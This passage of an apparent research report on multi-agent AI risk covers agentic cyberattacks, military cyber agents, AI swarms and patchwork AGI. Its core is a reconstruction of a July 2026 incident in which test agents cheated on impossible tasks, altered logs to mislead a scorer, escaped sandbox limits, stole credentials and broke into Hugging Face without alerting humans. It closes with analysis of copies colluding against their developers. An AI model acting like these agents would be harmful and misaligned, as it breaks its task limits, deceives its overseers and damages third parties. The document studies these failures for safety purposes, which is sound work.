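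The agents made mistakes that slowed the operators down. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is a smaller obstacle for an attacker who can succeed despite failing often, such as a criminal who tries thousands of poorly protected companies and needs only a few to pay.

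The operators rented their agents from Anthropic, so the company could cut them off. It banned their accounts as it found them over the following ten days, although the group had probably already given other teams access to some victims' systems. A state or criminal group that ran a model on its own computers would have no supplier to cut it off.

These figures all come from Anthropic, which sees only the use of its own models. The GTG-1002 case was also unusual at the time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 (6.5%) used models to move from one machine to others inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, although several low-risk actors used more than its 30 known attack techniques. It stood out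 because its agents linked the techniques into one continuous operation. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for misuse in general.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports its use by every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents took. In one criminal operation, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. Another attacker stole a victim's API key, the code that lets a program use a model at its owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so vetting customers would not have kept that attacker out. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so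 they show the range of attackers using the method but not how common it is.

### Military agents that outlast their orders

Five months before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argued that states would go further and build weapons that plan and carry out cyber operations with no person involved. Dubber and Lazar argue that losing control of one could cause a catastrophe. They set a lower threshold for catastrophe than Bales does, counting events of low or unknown probability that cause enormous losses, starting at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

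Dubber and Lazar first consider feasibility. Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attack's purpose. Dubber and Lazar cite AI tools that can perform each of the first six on their own, or nearly so. They think the remaining step is to join these tools under an "operations module" that plans and directs the rest. GTG-1002 supports much of this, since a commercial model using mostly off-the-shelf tools carried out most of an attack within months of their paper. People made the decisions in the final stage, which fits Dubber and Lazar's view that it is the hardest to automate, although the operators may have kept those decisions by choice.

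Dubber and Lazar argue that states would want such weapons because threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water gives them leverage over its government. A military agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys a state's leadership or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal to smaller countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry would then push states to deploy the agents before testing them fully. But a weapon that spreads through the world's networks can also damage the country that launched it. Dubber and Lazar also note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Governments might be as cautious with cyber weapons, though these are cheaper and their use is easier to deny.

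A military software agent outside its owner's control can copy itself to new machines, whereas an armed robot eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. The agent might also spread the parts of its model over many machines, with spares, so that it would keep working after defenders had cleaned some of them. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model scattered across slow connections would run poorly, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years. The agent could seize computers instead of earning money to rent them, which would avoid one difficulty of rogue replication. It would still have to hide from the people looking for it, and METR found in 2026 that agents were much weaker at stealth than at technical work.

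The argument is least detailed on how a state would lose control. Dubber and Lazar mention a deployment that goes wrong and an escape from a development laboratory. Their dead hand suggests that a state could also lose control without any misalignment. If a state orders an agent to keep attacking until it receives a signal, and the only people who can send the signal are dead or cut off, the agent will continue because it is obedient. A reliable way to withdraw the order would help, whereas making the agent more faithful to its orders would not.

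Critics may think autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks follow published rules, which makes them easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than 14 billion dollars of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. The worms show that crude software can be very costly, but not how much worse an intelligent version would be. Critics may also expect defenders to notice the traffic when a large model copies itself. Dubber and Lazar reply that defenders failed to detect several past thefts of hundreds of gigabytes in time.

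The last objection is that states could ban these weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, because cyber weapons become useless once a state reveals them to inspectors. Code also leaks, as when a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools made by the US National Security Agency. Dubber and Lazar would rather keep the weapons away from proxies and criminals, develop defences against them, and install manual controls that keep water and power running when computers fail. Manual controls would help against any attacker, even if military AI agents never exist.

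### Artificial crowds

Attackers can also use agents to influence public opinion, which may not require breaking into anything. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. One adversary could run thousands of such personas. The swarm is still a collective, even though someone outside it chose its aim.

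The article separates documented trends from projections. Language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and fake videos circulated during the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has duplicated articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. These cases show some features of a swarm, but none has all five.

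The rest is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm conditional. Swarms might plant the same view in many separate communities, so that people who rely on their peers' opinions mistake it for a broad consensus. They might harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or raise doubts about courts and election authorities until voters accept emergency rule. Some trends could limit the damage. People may move to smaller online communities or return to professional journalism, and social media companies have a reason to act because they lose money when users leave.

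Much of the forecast depends on whether a shortage of labour has limited propaganda. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran an influence campaign on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which AI could help overcome. But the limit may have been readers' attention rather than labour, in which case a thousand times as many posts would compete for the same few readers. Swarms might get around this by tailoring messages to each community and staying in it for years, but laboratory experiments cannot show whether that would work. The agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout could miss.

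An operator might also lose some control over a swarm. The article suggests that large groups of agents could develop their own norms and abandon their designers' constraints, although this is also a forecast.

To prevent attacks by swarms, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for patterns of coordination that are unlikely among independent people, without judging whether the posts are true. They expect attackers to adapt by making swarms resemble genuine grassroots movements, so the aim is to make attacks more expensive. Stronger identity checks would add to the expense but could endanger dissidents who rely on anonymity. They also want to disrupt the market for manipulation sold as a service. All these measures assume that a swarm has an operator whom higher costs can deter.

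### General ability without a general agent

Some groups might form without an operator. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arise this way. It defines AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and be able to test and correct it. Under the paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability appears first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone.

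In one example, an agent that has to write a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. If a network could divide up enough kinds of work like this, it could do whatever a person can. Such a network could form without anyone planning it, because businesses often prefer a cheap specialised agent to an expensive general one, and shared technical standards let agents from different companies find and use one another. The network might gain general ability slowly, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator. If agents could buy the skills they lack, the network might not need an orchestrator. People might still do some narrow or physical tasks while the agents set the objectives.

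The hypothesis is most plausible if individual agents remain good at some tasks and poor at others. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. METR's 2026 report describes agents that finish projects that would take an expert days or weeks. If one agent can do every part of a job, a company has less reason to combine several specialised ones. Price is the better argument for the hypothesis, because specialised agents may remain cheaper for most jobs even after general ones exist.

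Whether a patchwork has an aim depends on its organisation. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could form a group agent, as people form a corporation, with beliefs and motives that may differ from those of its members. Agents could also interact like traders in a market, where prices combine many separate decisions. The group agent is a collective with an aim, whereas the market has no aim, even if it can perform any task for a paying customer. The market could still be dangerous if a customer buys its services for a harmful purpose, if some of its agents form a group with an aim, or if trading has effects that nobody intended.

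There might also be no clear moment when a patchwork arrives. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore track whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, and whether stable, closely connected "intelligence cores" form inside the network. Their main safeguards are rules for the market. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. It would put up a deposit before taking on a high-risk task and lose the deposit if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading after a sudden rise in activity. They suggest that such a system may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

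These rules help only if the agents trade where the rules apply. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, sorts agent economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by how open they are to the human economy. By default, the economy is both spontaneous and open, so agents take part in ordinary business. The proposed safeguards suit a designed market with controlled borders, and somebody would have to persuade or compel companies to use it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so is also a possible leak. Safety checks can also make agents slower and more expensive, so agents that run them may lose customers to agents that don't.

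### Firms that nobody steers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes another scenario driven by competition. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Firms that hand decisions over to the software work faster and take business from those that don't. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Each firm aims, roughly, to maximise production, but its true objectives are encoded in a trained network that people cannot interpret.

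People receive cheap goods, so regulators find little of the consumer harm that competition law is meant to prevent. Company boards cannot tell whether the firms are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply so many basic needs that no one can stop the firms. The firms eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

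Critch tells several versions of this story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the firms. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency begin covering the Earth with factories at the start of the second year. He calls the pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, because it continues regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and different people can take the lead without changing the destination.

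The production web differs from the walkers because it is a market, not a collective with a shared aim. Critch decides against treating it as an agent because he thinks this would add more confusion than it is worth, though one could still ascribe a goal to it, as Hammond and colleagues do with other groups. In Critch's account, the web keeps moving in the same direction without a goal because competitive pressure replaces slow producers with fast ones.

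In Critch's story, people die partly because the firms have opaque objectives that nobody chose, which is misalignment spread across many companies. Competition alone does not explain the deaths. A firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders could also automate completely, join the web and produce as cheaply as its rivals, and its shareholders would not want it to destroy the air they breathe. The damage could also come from firms that serve their owners at everyone else's expense, as polluters do. Governments might fail to prevent it, because in one version of the story, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind economically. Better-aligned software would solve the problem of objectives nobody chose, but firms could still harm others to benefit their owners.

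A process without an aim has no orchestrator to shut down and no hidden plan for a safety test to find. If a regulator closes one firm, a competitor can take its customers. Critch wants both AI systems with strong preferences against marginalising people and an economy with less competitive pressure. He notes that it is sometimes easier to persuade a whole group of walkers to skip a restaurant than to hold back one of them. The economic equivalent would be rules that bind all competitors at once, across companies and countries. He leaves open how much competitive pressure is tolerable and how anyone would show that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

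## The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Like the production web in Critch's story, the group had no operator, but unlike that web, it had a common aim. Its members also worked out rules and a division of labour within days.

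Two long reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and wrote, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and concentrates on the break-in and the company's response. The reports are only partly independent, because both rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its own report.

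### Tasks that could not be solved

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counts as a failure. Some of the flaws can't be used to reach the flag, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of roughly 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, though some of those may be very hard rather than impossible.

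OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model trained for abilities including persistence and collaboration among agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

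Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct access to the internet. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal store, where users could see one another's activity. An agent with an impossible task would look for another way to get its flag. The store was one of the few things it could reach, and there it came across traces of the other agents. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

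Agents had communicated through the store before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents then began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, and a team at OpenAI had noticed both the notes and the internet use. A month later, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A security alert led staff to that run the next day, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store.

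OpenAI then rebuilt the store, erasing the old messages, and blocked some of the routes that agents had used. It restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders had not realised how significant the communication between agents was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

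The agents had a new message board within about a day. The old board's contents were gone, so they could not have learned of it by reading it. But the tasks and the shared store remained, and the research model had gone through training while the earlier boards existed. Removing one group's messages therefore did little to prevent another group from forming.

### The message board

Some agents were exchanging notes by the afternoon of 8 July. That evening, an agent that had not seen those notes started a second board, which became the main one. In its first message, the agent asked for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. More agents joined as OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

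These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Wijk and colleagues studied only the agents that used the board, so their figures do not show how most agents behaved or whether some found the board and ignored it.

About 37,000 of the messages shared information or ideas, about 19,000 asked questions or made requests, and fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait. Many messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them, but other agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

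Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target program. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the large projects that followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, were mainly attempts to understand or fool it.

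The mistake gave the agents a common aim. Each had its own target program, and a solution to one task would usually have been useless for another, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. The agents were a collective because they shared this aim and constantly adjusted to one another's work.

### Coordinators, rules and volunteers

On the morning of 9 July, a new agent arrived on the board with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent became the main coordinator of the work on the scorer and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% two days later. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others.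 Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

The successor had a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200, but other agents did most of the assigning. Unlike the orchestrator in a system like Anthropic's, it had not created the agents it directed and had no formal authority over them. OpenAI's training for collaboration may partly explain why so many of them complied.

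The agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could claim a resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another agent on the team had a copy, but the team had agreed that only the owner would make changes. The agent with the copy looked up how the group had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules did not always work so well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step and went ahead when none did. Other agents found that someone had overwritten their work despite a request to hold off.

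The agents picked up new ways of communicating by imitating each other. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but it never received a message. About five hours later, a different agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main message list had grown too long to use easily. It told others how to leave messages in its mailbox, and mailboxes gradually came into wider use.

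On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Within about an hour, agents were adding cryptographic signatures to important messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed for these checks and had sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

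Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group by running experiments that could reveal how the scorer worked. These experiments might crash the agent that ran them or leave it unable to finish. The successor appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agreed to an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others, and the volunteer appears to have run the experiment. In an early experiment, a volunteer tried to make its own environment restart and was never heard from again. The other agents then warned one another not to repeat the attempt.

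These experiments are the best evidence that some agents gave weight to the group's success as well as their own. But many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the calculated flag for their task and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it on itself, then decided the risk to its own task was too great and removed the experiment minutes before finishing.

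The investigators also could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much merely distracted them. The agents learned part of the command that ran the scorer. An agent working alone could not have done this, because the information became available only after an agent had submitted its answer. They also spent much effort trying to predict when their environments would restart, and several theories they were confident in were wrong. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

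### The break-in

The board's founder had noticed on 9 July that Hugging Face hosted a restricted dataset with records of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login credentials. The next day, another agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.

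Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials discovered a weakness it could use to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. After a second agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of the main coordinators of the attack and helped assign the others to separate "lanes". The successor that had led the work on the scorer played only a minor part.

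Within 13 hours of running that first command, the agents had administrator access to several clusters of Hugging Face's computers. In all, they ran commands on 41 of the machines that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also took credentials for other internal services, including the company's messaging platform.

About 700 agents took part, but only a few made the important discoveries, and OpenAI attributes the main confirmed sequence of break-ins to a single instance of the research model. The reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues gives the group a larger role, since one agent asked for credentials, another found them, and a third turned a data disclosure into control of a server. Once a method was on the board, many agents could repeat it and try different next steps at the same time.

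Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% of them quickly joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. The board was mostly about cheating, so the figure does not show what agents that had not spent hours on it would have done.

### Motives and refusals

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every reason the agents gave. Most agents gave several reasons.

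| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials that the group could use | 66 |
| Exploring to see what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

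About 60% of these agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The two accounts overlap, because 89 of the 100 agents at least partly wanted solutions or records. But they suggest different remedies. Better protection of the answers would not have stopped an agent that could already calculate its flag and wanted to know how OpenAI would check it.

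Only 21 agents mentioned helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Elsewhere on the board, agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how access to Hugging Face would help, hoping to find something useful.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for agents that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, and found none. Some agents raised ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing.

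There were a few exceptions. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could use a hijacked account to email a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent. The agent that vetoed it appears to be the one that had found the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers, so it evidently objected to manipulating a person but not to the break-in.

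A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between 3 and 6 cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others thought they had no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

Agents also tried to alter the records of their actions, mainly to mislead the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

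### How the attack subsided

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. The eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs but do not know what it was. The attack had also revealed little useful information about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, one agent mistook the lost connection for a service problem and waited for the service to recover. Another reported on the board that its credential no longer worked.

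The case cannot show whether the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the coordinators did. The group partly survived. On 13 July, the remaining agents regained administrator control of OpenAI's software store, and one of them took on a coordinating role.

Six days later, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. In one test that day, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A later group could therefore build on an earlier group's work even if none of the earlier agents were still running.

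OpenAI was slow to recognise its part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the ExploitGym tests, and by 20 July it had linked them to the break-in. It stopped the tests and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. By 25 July, it had ended all training and use of the research model.

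This fits METR's conclusion in May that a rogue deployment could not survive a determined effort to shut it down, but OpenAI had earlier chances to make that effort. Staff had investigated the agents' activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the tests resumed anyway. In hindsight, OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

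### How far the evidence can be trusted

OpenAI chose the dates of the outside investigation, agreed to its seven questions and could remove any information that was not public. Wijk and colleagues say they noted in the text any removal that was important to their conclusions. The company let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They stand by their findings but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting decisions.

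Their access to data improved over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts, then got about 285, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received nearly 1,200, some of which they already had. To test how complete this final set was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find who had written each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of nearly all the others.

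Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the agents seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the labels for motives, which the investigators had no time to check closely.

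They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so they could not repeat the test with solvable tasks, or without a message board, to see which conditions mattered. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI reviewed the training and found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate, and that training had then reinforced this. It also found that the more serious cases became much more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model. The scope of the independent investigation did not include checking these claims.

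### A major warning or a narrower failure

Cotra, speaking for herself rather than METR, regards the attack as a major warning. The best-known cases of cheating from six months earlier involved single agents that changed a test or looked up an answer file. She thinks that, compared with those cases, this incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She points to how many agents were involved, how they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how willing they were to deceive.

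Cotra believes that another jump of this size could give agents a motive to maintain a hidden rogue deployment, and that they will probably be able to set one up within six months. The group could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control over the development of its successors. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. The agents in July were not trying hard to hide from people, but she thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer. A later group might therefore not give such a clear warning.

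"More than halfway" is a judgment, and the remaining steps may differ in kind from those already taken. In July, the agents communicated, divided up work and attacked an outside company. The records contain no evidence that they wanted anything beyond the end of the test or had a plan for dealing with the people who could switch them off. The Agent-4 collective in *AI 2027* has both longer-term goals and such a plan. More agents and better cooperation would not by themselves produce either, although training that rewards longer and more ambitious projects might.

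OpenAI interprets the incident more narrowly, as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. A month before the two reports, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The missing safeguards also mattered. In preliminary experiments with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use, models taking ExploitGym were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

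The vocabulary may also make the events seem more human than they were. Agents wrote about "sacrifice" and the "collective", and the investigators describe some of their behaviour as altruism. Language models learn from human writing, so they tend to describe the end of a program in the words people use for death, and an excited message is not evidence that an agent felt excited. In plainer terms, some agents took steps that gave useful information to others but lowered their own chance of passing. This description makes the agents seem less like comrades, but it doesn't change the facts of the break-in or the division of labour.

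A group of agents whose goal ends with the task is dangerous only for a limited time, but this doesn't limit the damage it can do before then. Agents whose only goal was to pass a test took private data from Hugging Face. The result about safeguards is more reassuring for OpenAI's customers than for OpenAI, because research and training often run without those safeguards, and new models go through both before anyone outside the company can use them.

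One part of the incident, contact between agents that are supposed to work separately, seems to be fairly common. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, including on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar message boards among other companies' agents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents had used other runs' public code and accounts. The attack itself was more unusual. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a collective of agents acting offensively without authorisation.

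## Why separate agents might share an aim

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a common aim largely because OpenAI had set so many of them tasks that no model could solve. Threat models about millions of agents need a more general reason to expect separate agents to work together. One common argument holds that AI agents will tend to side with one another against people. If it is right, companies gain little by using some AI systems to check others, because the checkers will join in. The argument has five premises:

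1. Many AI agents will have aims that conflict with what people want from them.
2. These aims will be the same, or at least compatible enough for all the agents to gain if people lose control.
3. Agents can achieve more against human opposition together than separately.
4. Agents will recognise this and trust one another enough to act on it.
5. Too few agents will refuse to take part, or report the others, to stop them.

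There is good evidence that some agents have aims that conflict with what people want, if we count aims as modest as passing a test by cheating. There is much less evidence that agents have lasting hostile goals. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that agents may not need lasting goals to turn against their instructions as a group. A situation that makes one instance misaligned will probably do the same to others, so a large group could suddenly turn even if the same agents behave well everywhere else.

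Whether agents gain by working together depends on the task. Anthropic compared a coordinated group with independent agents that each searched a different part of a program for security flaws. Both arrangements found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of text processed. Anderson thinks groups have a bigger advantage in real attacks, because they can act in many places before defenders respond and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide what to look for.

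No agent on the July message board alerted OpenAI. But Anderson points out that these agents had probably found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually willing to join in. The rest of the argument depends on whether agents have compatible aims and can trust one another.

### Aims about the world and aims about oneself

Copies of a model can completely share an aim about the world. Suppose the model's aim is to have as many trees planted as possible. Every copy has the same aim, and it need not matter which one plants the trees. A copy might even accept being shut down if the others could then plant more.

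Suppose the model wants "that I get the reward". Each copy would describe its aim in the same words, but "I" refers to a different instance each time, so every copy has a different aim. If there is only one reward, their identical weights make them rivals. Training could encourage this rivalry. Anderson warns that if developers reward each member of a team according to its apparent contribution, agents may leave the work to others, claim credit dishonestly, or hide what they have done so that nobody else can take credit for it.

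Agents that each want something for themselves can still cooperate. In July, one agent passing did not prevent another from passing, so agents that each wanted to pass could work together to fool the scorer. Aims about the world can also conflict. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents worked on a shared codebase with slightly different instructions, such as converting it to different programming languages. They could not all succeed, and they tried to stop and shut down one another. Some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

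It is unclear which kind of aim current training tends to produce. The July volunteers are weak evidence of concern for the group, because many thought they had already failed. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag for their task, for fear that looking would disqualify them. The warnings brought no obvious benefit to the agents that gave them.

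### The dilemma between copies

Copies that care only about themselves might still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each expects the other to reason as it does. Suppose two copies have carried out a forbidden project together. Each has to decide, without contacting the other, whether to keep quiet (cooperate) or report the project to the developer (defect). The numbers are each outcome's value to the copy deciding.

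| | The other keeps quiet | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 5 | 1 |

Reporting pays more whatever the other copy does, but both copies do better if both keep quiet than if both report.

Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. The expected payoffs are then:

Keep quiet: 3 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 3q

Report: 1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

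Under evidential decision theory, a copy treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, so it should keep quiet when 3q exceeds 5 − 4q, or when q is above 5/7 (about 71%). If q is 90%, keeping quiet is worth 2.7 and reporting 1.4. If q is 50%, keeping quiet is worth 1.5 and reporting 3.

Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes, so they reject the step from "the other will probably do what I do" to "so I should keep quiet". The copies have no contact, so neither choice affects the other. If the other copy keeps quiet with probability p, reporting is worth 1 + 4p and keeping quiet is worth 3p, so reporting is better by 1 + p for any p. The two choices are correlated because the copies have the same weights, and a copy cannot change its weights by choosing differently. Similarly, if a gene caused both a love of coffee and heart disease, and coffee itself were harmless,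 giving up coffee would not prevent heart disease.

Evidential theorists answer that when copies meet, evidential reasoners usually get 3 and causal reasoners get 1. Causal theorists reply that this shows only that a cooperative partner is useful, and that anyone with such a partner would do even better by reporting.

How actual models would choose and the value of q are both empirical questions. Identical weights do not guarantee a high q, because instances come to differ. In July, one agent withdrew from a risky experiment it had proposed, while others volunteered for such experiments. A high q can also help people, because if one copy would report the project, nearly all would.

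The dilemma disappears if the copies share an aim about the world. Suppose each cares about the total payoff rather than its own payoff. The total is 6 if both keep quiet, 5 if one reports and 2 if both do. Keeping quiet is then better whatever the other copy does, and both decision theories recommend it. Copies with such an aim would need much less trust in each other.

### The same obstacle

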